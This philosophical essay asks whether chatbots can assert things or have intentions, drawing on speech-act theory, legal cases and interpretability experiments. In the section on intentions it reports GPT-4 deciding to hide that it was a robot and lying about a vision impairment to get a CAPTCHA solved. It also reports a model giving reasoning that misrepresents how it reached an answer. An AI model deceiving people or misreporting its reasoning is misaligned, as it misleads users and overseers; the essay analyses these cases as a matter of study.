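Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, because people's judgements of their answers shape them during training. To show why these two requirements are not enough for assertion, they imagine a thermometer with a feedback button, which people press when a reading seems wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to people's distrust, but it doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20°C, and pressing the button doesn't seem to be a sanction.

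The thermometer has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn think having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something in oneself or one's environment, and they see little reason to think current chatbots are conscious or care about anything. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that we can trust an unreliable model less, as we would a faulty thermometer, but that this isn't the same as sanctioning it. In a keynote talk, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) also held that a commitment exists only if breaking it can have consequences, which may range from mild annoyance to loss of freedom.

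The requirement to have interests, which belongs to a demanding conception of agency, excludes the airline's model. The model may well be an agent by Butlin's own earlier standard, which depends on reinforcement learning. So even someone who accepts a functional account of agency may deny that a chatbot can assert.

We plausibly rely on people's word partly because they have something to lose. But a dying man who no longer cares what people think of him can still assert that the money is under the floorboards. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is the kind of being that people can sanction, even if no sanction would bother him now. Companies are a harder case. Air Canada isn't conscious, yet it can state its refund policy and lose business if customers stop believing it. Perhaps this loss matters only because it hurts the airline's staff and shareholders. But then an entity can make assertions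 because of other people's interests, and one would have to explain why the airline's interests don't allow its chatbot to make them too.

### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. Chatbots' outputs have the function of informing people. They also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning, pretending and stating, and we worry about falsehoods in their statements but not in their stories. And they often behave as people who assert things should. Unlike a recorded announcement, a current model can give its grounds if a customer questions the 90-day rule, and can withdraw the claim if she shows it the airline's page.

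They then review four objections, and argue that each shows only that chatbots have the relevant feature in part:

- **Understanding.** Asserting requires understanding one's words, and a system that has only read text may not understand "red" or "sad". Williams and Bayne reply that blind people partly understand "red", and that many leading chatbots now process images and sound.
- **Attitudes.** Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but doesn't assert it. Asserting seems to require at least the capacity for beliefs and intentions. They reply that models may have states that are somewhat like beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, for example, found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether statements were true. Changing this activity made the models treat false statements as true, and the reverse.
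- **Other minds.** On Grice's account, a speaker needs intentions about what her hearer will believe and recognise. Models' reasoning about minds has often proved brittle in tests, but small children's is limited too, and adults may often manage with simple shortcuts.
- **Norms.** A speaker must stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They reply that chatbots largely follow these norms, and that meeting two of the three requirements for sanctions is a partial success.

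A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may not meet all the conditions for assertion. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and compare it with a child's first hesitant steps, which are not quite walking. They think chatbots are also proto-asserters, with different strengths and weaknesses from toddlers. They say a thermometer isn't one because it can't defend its readings or switch from stating to asking, and has nothing much like a belief.

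Some philosophers reply that speech acts don't come in degrees, since nobody can partly make a bet. This is more convincing for bets than for assertions, because a bet needs definite terms that two people accept. The greater difficulty is that calling the chatbot's statement a proto-assertion doesn't establish who owes the customer anything. Parents can answer for a child's mistake because of their relation to her, not because her assertion was incomplete.

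*Assertion and Belief* (2026) adds newer evidence about norms by studying how language models treat Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying, "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." The models judge what an imaginary speaker, Robin, may say in 12 situations, and the paper compares their judgements with several possible rules. One rule lets her say anything true. Others make exceptions for reading aloud, teasing and slips of the tongue, but otherwise let her assert only what her evidence justifies, or only what she believes. The models' judgements most likely follow the rule about belief.

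This supports Williams and Bayne's suggestion that models have some implicit grasp of the norms. But a model can apply a norm to Robin without being bound by it, just as a spectator can know the rules of chess without playing.

### Knowing and caring about the hearer

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, denies that chatbots assert anything, but not because they lack consciousness or interests. He doesn't even deny that they have intentions. His argument is about what their intentions can be about:

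1. Language models cannot understand causes.
2. Understanding beliefs and desires requires a theory of what causes them and what they cause, known as a theory of mind.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Asserting requires an intention about the hearer's beliefs, and about her recognising that intention.
5. So language models cannot assert.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that statistics about what goes with what don't reveal what causes what. Church records from Murcia, in Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 a day was 71% more likely to be rainy when the church there had held prayers for rain during the month before. Economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because a long dry spell makes people pray and also tends to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, the records show that

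P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

but it doesn't follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

Here "do(prayer)" means that somebody makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The records are compatible with prayer causing rain and with drought causing both the prayer and the rain, so a system can't determine which is right from the records alone.

This is a weak basis for a conclusion about current chatbots. Their training texts contain explanations and reports of experiments as well as correlations. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act and then adjusts it based on the result. A model that changes a line of code and runs the program again is intervening, not just observing. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and mainly wants to show what follows if it is true.

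Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. Another study asked questions with six layers of mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), and GPT-4 was right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

Tiehen replies that models could pass such tests by learning how words go together. A child has to infer that someone who is crying is in pain, but the word "pain" appears next to "crying" in the text a model learns from. He argues that if models really understood minds, they would use this understanding constantly, for example to plead, threaten or lie in pursuit of their goals. He accepts that regular behaviour of this kind would be much better evidence against his view than test scores, and that experiments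 in which models seem to deceive people deliberately may be relevant. More ordinary behaviour also counts, such as when the conference assistant corrects a caterer who has misread the number of guests, since it seems to be using information about what the caterer believes.

Tiehen grants that a chatbot's sentences have their conventional meaning, so on his view "You can apply within 90 days" would still be false. He also notes that his argument may not work on other theories of speech acts. If asserting means expressing a belief, rather than trying to produce one in a hearer, a system might assert something without having the concept of belief.

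Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks it matters more that speakers care about their hearers' purposes. He uses "assertion" for passing on knowledge by giving one's word. Assertion in this sense requires the ability to cooperate, which requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Respect in a joint activity has to be mutual. If you take my aims into account and I ignore yours, I am mooching off you. But he thinks we don't owe language models this kind of respect, so he concludes that they don't have it for us and can't assert.

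One might object that this is only a point about words. An airport announcement gives passengers the same knowledge whether an employee or a computer makes it, so we could just call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that quasi-assertion either depends on cooperation too, in which case models can't do it, or passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps more as a reliable clock does.

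But a model that asks a customer for her travel dates and adjusts its answer seems to have something like the disposition he describes. We needn't infer that it lacks this disposition just because we owe it nothing. Perhaps the disposition creates a duty only in a being for whom things can go well or badly. In that case the argument depends on interests, as Butlin and Viebahn's does.

In the talk abstract *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili traces much of the dispute to different ideas of what asserting requires. He proposes accepting that machines' utterances satisfy these ideas to different degrees, rather than choosing one. The airline's model, for example, presents the 90-day rule as true and can defend it, but has nothing to lose if the rule is wrong. This explains why people's intuitions conflict and may be the most sensible position on the word "assert", but it doesn't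 tell a customer whom to ask for a refund.

### The girl who went to buy flour

An obvious answer is that the airline speaks through its chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that people or companies, or in some cases nobody, bear the final responsibility for what machines say. Williams and Bayne recount his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour. When she asks for it, she is making his request. When one party makes an assertion through another in this way, it is called a proxy assertion, and the first party, like the father, is the principal.

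This fits a chatbot with prewritten replies well. If someone at Air Canada wrote or approved the 90-day rule, the airline asserted it, as it would have on a printed notice. It fits a language model less well, because nobody chose the words. Suppose the girl tells the shopkeeper, without any instruction, that her father will pay on Friday. If he often sends her to the shop and has always paid afterwards, he may have to honour what she said, even though he hasn't promised anything and may not know that anyone thinks he has. So someone can be answerable for a statement they didn't make.

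The airline might still commit itself in advance to whatever its model says. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department implicitly endorses. Similarly, someone who signs a blank cheque can be bound by an amount he didn't choose. An airline that puts a model on its website under its own name might be making a similar commitment, though a warning that answers may be wrong would make the endorsement less clear. But nobody has given this kind of endorsement to everything a general-purpose chatbot says, so OpenAI didn't assert that Balzac was married in Berdychiv when ChatGPT said so.

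Williams and Bayne report a further problem, raised by Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies read from a script and only pass on someone else's assertion. Others, such as a press officer answering unexpected questions, have some freedom and make their own assertions about what the principal thinks. The airline's model has no script containing the 90-day rule. But if it is like the press officer, it must itself be able to assert, which again raises all the questions about its beliefs, intentions and interests.

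The signer of a blank cheque is bound even if a machine picks the amount at random, and the machine doesn't have to assert anything. An airline could likewise be bound by its model's words without the model being a spokesperson. This gives the customer what she needs, a commitment from the airline, but it doesn't explain what the model is doing when it talks to her.

### When nobody seems to owe the hearer anything

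Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxies can't solve the problem. A responsibility gap arises when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event, but nobody is a suitable target, usually because nobody could control or predict the event. In an example from Andreas Matthias, a lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

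According to Löhr, speech creates a special kind of gap, because its obligations are owed to particular people. A woman who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, which tells its user that a film starts at 8 pm. That is the time in Hong Kong, but the user is back in Amsterdam. Alexa promises to be more careful. We can only describe this exchange with words like "assert" and "promise", which imply that someone owes the user something. But Alexa doesn't seem capable of owing anything, and nobody else made the promise.

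Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them. He prefers to broaden it.

Moffatt's case suggests that the gap is smaller than this when a company provides the chatbot. The airline owed a duty of care to Moffatt in particular. An employee also admitted the mistake and noted it so that the airline could correct the chatbot, which is some of what we expect from a person who has said something false. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, a test that doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the chatbot's exact sentence. The gap is wider if someone downloads a model and runs it at home, because there may be no company in the conversation.

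A broader notion of responsibility could still be useful if it meant only that a chatbot should give reasons and correct itself. But a chatbot can't pay for a flight, and if companies could say the chatbot itself was responsible, they would have the excuse that Rivers rejected.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that only the human participants are accountable, however capable the model becomes. On his view, being able to make a commitment means having a position in a social practice rather than an ability that a test could reveal. Others can challenge and sanction a speaker in that position, and the speaker bears the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

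### What law can settle

Two American decisions from May 2025 also concerned chatbots' statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about ChatGPT's reliability and could not reasonably have taken the output as stating facts. The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that the host had suffered no damage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots over her son's suicide. The company invoked the right to free speech, but a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

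In both *Moffatt* and *Walters*, the outcome depended partly on what it was reasonable for the reader to believe. The same words from the same model can therefore count as a representation on an airline's website but not as a statement of fact in a conversation full of warnings. This makes sense if the purpose is to decide who should bear a loss. But it means that we can't infer from a company's winning a case that its chatbot isn't an agent, or from its liability that the chatbot is one, since a landlord may be liable when a tile falls off his roof.

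The law can also give duties to new kinds of entities, as it did with companies. A legislature could let an AI system own money and be sued for it. The system would then have a legal position, and perhaps the kind of standing that Fenoglio describes. But a legislature cannot decide whether losing the money would be bad for the system, as Butlin and Viebahn require.

### What usage can settle

Ordinary usage matters more for deciding what words mean. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) ran an experiment with 399 people and found that they would credit a robot with an intention to deceive, call its false statement a lie, and blame it as they would a person.

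Andres Rosero and colleagues later surveyed 498 people using stories about deceptive robots. According to QUT, an Australian university, respondents recognised every type of deception as deceptive, but 58% thought a robot could be justified in lying about something other than itself to spare someone's feelings or prevent harm. In one story, a medical robot lets a woman with Alzheimer's disease believe that her husband is still alive. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) quotes a caution that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more about how people see such behaviour.

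These studies are about robots in stories, so they don't show what customers think of an airline's chatbot. They do suggest that people don't reserve the word "lie" for humans. But this doesn't favour a functional conception of agency over a demanding one, because Kneer's participants also credited the robot with an intention to deceive, and may have imagined that it had a mind much like ours.

*Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein*, the abstract of another talk, distinguishes two ways of using words, one that counts a model's output as speech and one that doesn't, and holds that neither is more correct. That is reasonable if the only question is whether to say that the chatbot "told" a customer about the refund. It is less helpful when someone calls the chatbot a liar, because that implies it intended to deceive the customer, and agreeing on how to use the word "liar" wouldn't show that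 it did.

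## Experiments on whether a model intended its own words

A written plan to deceive someone would be better evidence of an intention than a false statement alone. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included what looked like such a plan. During safety tests, the model had access to TaskRabbit, a website where people hire freelancers for small jobs. It sent a worker a request to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep automated programs out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and added that it should make up an excuse. It then replied to the worker that it had a vision impairment.

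The excuse seems to fit Grice's analysis, because the worker's only evidence of a vision impairment was GPT-4's claim to have one. If GPT-4 intended the worker to believe the claim, it presumably also relied on the worker to see that it was offering an explanation.

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that communicative intentions are fairly stable, fit with the speaker's other aims and beliefs, and often serve larger aims. For example, a philosophy professor may intend to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of a larger intention to teach her students. They argue that language models probably lack intentions like these. A model told to answer as a bird scientist will mostly give factual answers, but the same model told to answer as a conspiracy theorist may claim that birds are robots.

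GPT-4's goal also came entirely from the people who gave it the task. But the lie was its own way of reaching that goal, so Millière and Buckner allow that the case might count against the claim that language models can't form communicative intentions at all. They add that it is only an anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine. Their point about stability is somewhat weaker now, because an assistant that spends two weeks organising a conference keeps the same aim throughout and takes many smaller steps towards it. The aim still comes from the user, but employees often get their aims at work from a boss too.

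### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

GPT-4's note reveals an intention only if it reflects what produced the excuse. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4. When the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would fit.

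A model's later explanation of what it did can also be wrong. The same researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports a case closer to GPT-4's. When he led a model to accept as its own a word it hadn't chosen, it also made up a reason for choosing it.

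A note can guide behaviour even if it isn't an accurate report. A shopper buys eggs because "eggs" is on her list, whatever made her write it down. GPT-4 wrote its note before its reply, so the note could influence the reply through the attention mechanism. To test this, a researcher could change "make up an excuse" to "tell the truth" in the note and see whether the reply changed. Stone and Stojnić doubt that reasoning steps make much difference to whether a system intends what it says. They think such steps may make its output more coherent, but that the system still selects that output according to the same trained preferences.

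If the note did guide the reply, someone with a functional conception of agency could credit GPT-4 with a brief intention to deceive. Someone with a demanding conception could answer that GPT-4 had learned from many stories about people making excuses, and that it didn't matter to GPT-4 whether the worker believed its excuse. The note also doesn't show that GPT-4 met Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for an implicit intention, because the note is text and the standard requires an internal representation that leads to the right words. To find one, we would have to look at what the network did with the note.

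### Commitments and guiding representations

The philosopher Michael Bratman has a stricter standard for intentions. He says an intention is a commitment that limits later choices. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train to Barcelona on Friday. She buys a ticket, arranges a meeting for after she arrives and stops looking at flights. She may therefore miss a cheap flight that appears on Wednesday, but she doesn't have to reconsider the whole trip every day. Merely wanting to go to Barcelona wouldn't rule out any options, and an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense needn't either.

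Stone and Stojnić doubt that picking high-scoring text involves a commitment of Bratman's kind. We can write the choice that training favours as:

y* = argmax R(x, y)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a possible reply, and R is the reward model's score for that reply. The best reply, y*, is the one with the highest score. A system that chose replies this way could change course whenever another continuation scored higher, whereas the woman with the train ticket has stopped comparing her options. Stone and Stojnić add that engineers often give chatbots further instructions, retrieved documents or text from other programs. These may limit what a chatbot produces, but they don't make it better at recognising what the user needs to know.

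But an ordinary chatbot doesn't use the reward model while writing. Training might have led it to settle on something early and stick to it, if doing so tended to earn higher scores. Natural selection doesn't require commitments either, yet people make them. So we have to look at what trained models do.

### States that stand for an author's intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how training on prediction alone could produce states that work somewhat like intentions. He describes the writing of a text in three steps, based on Bratman's account:

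1. An author has beliefs B and desires D.
2. These lead to a communicative intention I, with probability P(I | B, D).
3. The intention leads to a text U, with probability P(U | I).

A language model receives only text, but it can predict that text better if it infers what the writer believes and wants. Suppose a text begins by stating the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else such a writer would believe.

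Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first believed a set of statements A, the second believed set B, and the third believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling which kind of author had written each one. By the fifth token of a new article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of what it produced came from set A.

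He also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit came to indicate whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed this unit at a very high or very low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

Like an intention to praise a product, the unit makes the network produce praise. This is enough for a modest functional claim, and it meets the causal part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard. But the unit may represent a likely author's attitude rather than one of the network's own. A novelist can work out how a jealous husband would write a letter without being jealous, and someone with a demanding conception of agency can say that the network does no more than this, and does it without a novelist's understanding. Andreas denies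 that his encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent with communicative intentions, because the beliefs it expresses differ from one article to the next, but he thinks that networks like this could be part of systems that communicate intentionally.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic also studied how it writes couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

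To find out, the researchers used an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into about 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these two features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

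Adding or suppressing a feature changed more than the last word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night." With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In the couplet about the carrot, suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line so that it led to "habit".

This is closer to a commitment in Bratman's sense than anything in GPT-4's note, because an early state limits later words and helps select ones that lead to the rhyme. But two rhymes were active at the line break, so the model may only have narrowed its options. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would stick to "rabbit" if a better ending became available halfway through the line, as a committed writer might. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method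 may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

A functional theorist can reasonably say that the model sometimes intends to use a word before writing it. But planning to end a line with "rabbit" isn't a communicative intention, because it isn't an intention to make a reader believe something. A demanding theorist can compare the model to a chess program, which chooses moves to set up later ones but, in her view, doesn't intend anything.

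The model seems to meet the causal part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, since an internal state leads it to write "rabbit" and changing that state changes the word. But they also require the state to represent rabbits, and it may represent only the word and how people use it. The feature for "green" also responds to misspellings, so it isn't tied to one spelling, but this doesn't show that it represents the colour.

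### Do other models plan their rhymes?

The researchers used a model and tools that people outside Anthropic can't inspect. In 2026, other researchers looked for the same thing in open models and got mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, weakened a model's features for one rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and steered it towards another. In the larger Qwen-3 models they tested, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the last word of the second line. The middle of the line changed too, but this didn't seem to help the model reach the new rhyme. The steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original middle as after the changed one, and an unsteered model given the changed middle still produced the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forwards, towards a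 rhyme, but show no strong sign of planning backwards from it. The decision to take the train to Barcelona does more than such a plan, because it also leads to steps that make the journey possible.

Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found better evidence of backward planning in a simpler task. A model has to write "an" before answering a question with "owl" and "a" before answering with "hawk". Steering models towards one answer or the other changed their choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models tested. Steering at the last word of the first line also changed rhymes in every model, but steering at the line break worked only in some.

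Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Steering affected the rhyme only when applied at or next to the last token before the rhyming word, where it could act almost directly on the next word. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin also replaced the network's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

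The last test is especially useful because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin presents his results as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the models he used. The evidence so far suggests that planning ahead is more common in larger models, but it doesn't support crediting every language model with intentions about its next line.

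### A word that the model didn't choose

The rhyme experiments changed what a model was about to write. In a study Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey tested whether a model could identify afterwards which of its words it had meant to write.

In one experiment, a researcher showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. They might have known this by recomputing what they would have answered, or by using an internal state left over from before the answer.

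To tell these apart, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier states. He recorded its internal activity just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for similar requests about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that stands for the concept. He then added it to the network's state h while the model was processing the original sentence:

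h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly he added the concept. Adding it left the text unchanged but made the model more likely to report that it had meant to say "bread".

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words and measured how often each model called its answer an accident. He included several checks:

- He planted a randomly chosen different concept instead of the matching one, in case any interference with the network would have the same effect. In Claude Opus 4.1, the matching concept reduced the number of apologies more than a random one did.
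- He planted the matching concept after the inserted word, during the question about whether it was an accident. This didn't have a similar effect, so the timing mattered.
- He asked the model to copy out the original sentence, to make sure that it could still process the text correctly.

The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, it was strongest just over halfway through the model's layers. After accepting "bread" as its own, the model explained why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the explanation because it was so strange. With another word, it gave a more plausible explanation and stood by it.

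A functional theorist can conclude that an earlier state of the network does part of what a prior intention does for a person, because the model uses that state to classify a word as its own or not. People also make up reasons for their own behaviour, so the model's false explanations don't show that it had no such state. But Lindsey inserted both the word and the concept himself, so the experiment doesn't show that an intention produced the word. By itself, it doesn't meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, which requires the representation to cause the words. The rhyme experiment is better evidence of a representation causing the words.

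It is also unclear whether the planted state counts as an intention to say "bread". It may only make bread seem connected with the sentence. Someone who has just read about a bakery may accept "bread" when a friend says it on her behalf, because the word fits, even if she had planned to say "cake". The tests with random concepts don't rule this out, because those concepts wouldn't make "bread" fit any better. Lindsey says the mechanism might be shallow and narrow. A demanding theorist can accept every result and still deny that the model ever meant anything, because looking up an earlier state doesn't require understanding or consciousness.

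### Haggis and other topics

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They asked it to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting. Over fifty attempts, the chatbot version chose the same few foods much more often than the base model did. They found the same pattern for sports, inventions and five other subjects. G. and Lindsey take this to mean that the chatbot version commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

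Repeatedly choosing the same food may be only a strong habit, though. A man who nearly always orders pizza hasn't necessarily decided on pizza before he opens the menu. Better evidence comes from what happened when G. and Lindsey started the model's answer for it, for example with "Haggis is". They measured how uncertain it then was about each next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and higher if many tokens are possible. In the chatbot version, entropy after "Haggis is" was higher when the user had asked about any food than when the user had asked about haggis. In the base model, it was lower. This suggests the opening conflicted with something the chatbot version was already set to write.

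G. and Lindsey also asked the model whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. In five of the eight topics, it could usually tell when somebody had. But when the researchers replaced its stored states for the user's question about any food with those for a question about haggis, it nearly always said that the opening was its own. They could also cause the reverse mistake in all eight topics, making the model disown an answer it had chosen freely. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored states only when asked who wrote it.

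G. and Lindsey describe the stored states as the model's intent, but these states also contain information about what the user asked. After the replacement, the model may only have been comparing its answer with a request for a description of haggis, which it could do without having intended any particular answer. The uncertainty results are less open to this objection, because haggis does answer a request for any food. They give a functional theorist some reason to speak of an intended topic, but a demanding theorist can attribute them to habit. It also isn't clear that they show a representation of haggis leading to the words, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

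### Having an intention and knowing about it

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned another of Lindsey's experiments. He told models that he might plant a "thought" in their internal activity, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it made no false reports in 100 trials where nothing was planted. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate success with no false reports, and traced the ability mostly to posttraining.

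Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were noticing only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the network unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Given a choice between a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and no interference, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

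Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The open models they tested could often detect that something was wrong but not identify the concept involved. The models' guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

These criticisms apply less directly to the experiment with the inserted word. A general sense that something is unusual wouldn't explain why planting "bread" makes a model accept "bread" more than planting another concept does. But Singh and colleagues also argue that real introspection requires one of a system's states to represent another as the system's own, and that correct answers alone can't show this. The model might just match the word against an earlier state, without representing that state as an intention.

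A model could have implicit intentions even if every claim about introspection turned out to be false, because a speaker doesn't have to be able to report an implicit intention. The criticism matters more on a demanding conception of agency that requires self-awareness, since it removes one of the few results that seemed to support self-awareness in models.

### Recognising what a user wants

Other experiments look inside a model for representations of another person's intentions. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages from people who had just made something, such as a birdhouse. Some wanted the model to share their pride, and others wanted to hear about the flaws. The messages ended with the same words, so only the earlier part showed which response the person wanted.

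A simple classifier using Qwen2.5-3B's internal state at one layer could distinguish the two kinds of message with 100% accuracy, even in wordings it hadn't seen. A classifier using only the messages' words did no better than chance. But the model didn't always act on this information. When people wanted recognition, the model held back from unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. This rose to 98% after Kwon changed the model's internal activity in a direction related to the distinction. All six models he compared had the representation, but only three clearly failed to act on it.

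Representing what a user wants is different from intending to provide it. A waiter may know that a customer wants the bill without intending to bring it. So Kwon's results don't show that the models had communicative intentions, although they count against the view that models track nothing about a user's mind. On a functional conception, one might say that the steered model has a simple intention to give recognition, since an internal state now guides its reply. A demanding theorist can say that Kwon merely adjusted a mechanism. The result comes close to meeting the causal part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, but it concerns the kind of reply the model gives, not what its individual words refer to.

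A test closer to Grice's analysis would have to combine the two kinds of experiment. Suppose the conference assistant writes to a caterer who has misread sixty guests as sixteen. A researcher could look for an internal state that represents the caterer's mistake, and change it to represent him as having the right number. If the assistant then stopped correcting him, although his email still said sixteen, its words would depend on what it represented him as believing. The researcher would still have to show that the assistant was relying on the caterer to recognise what it was trying to tell him.
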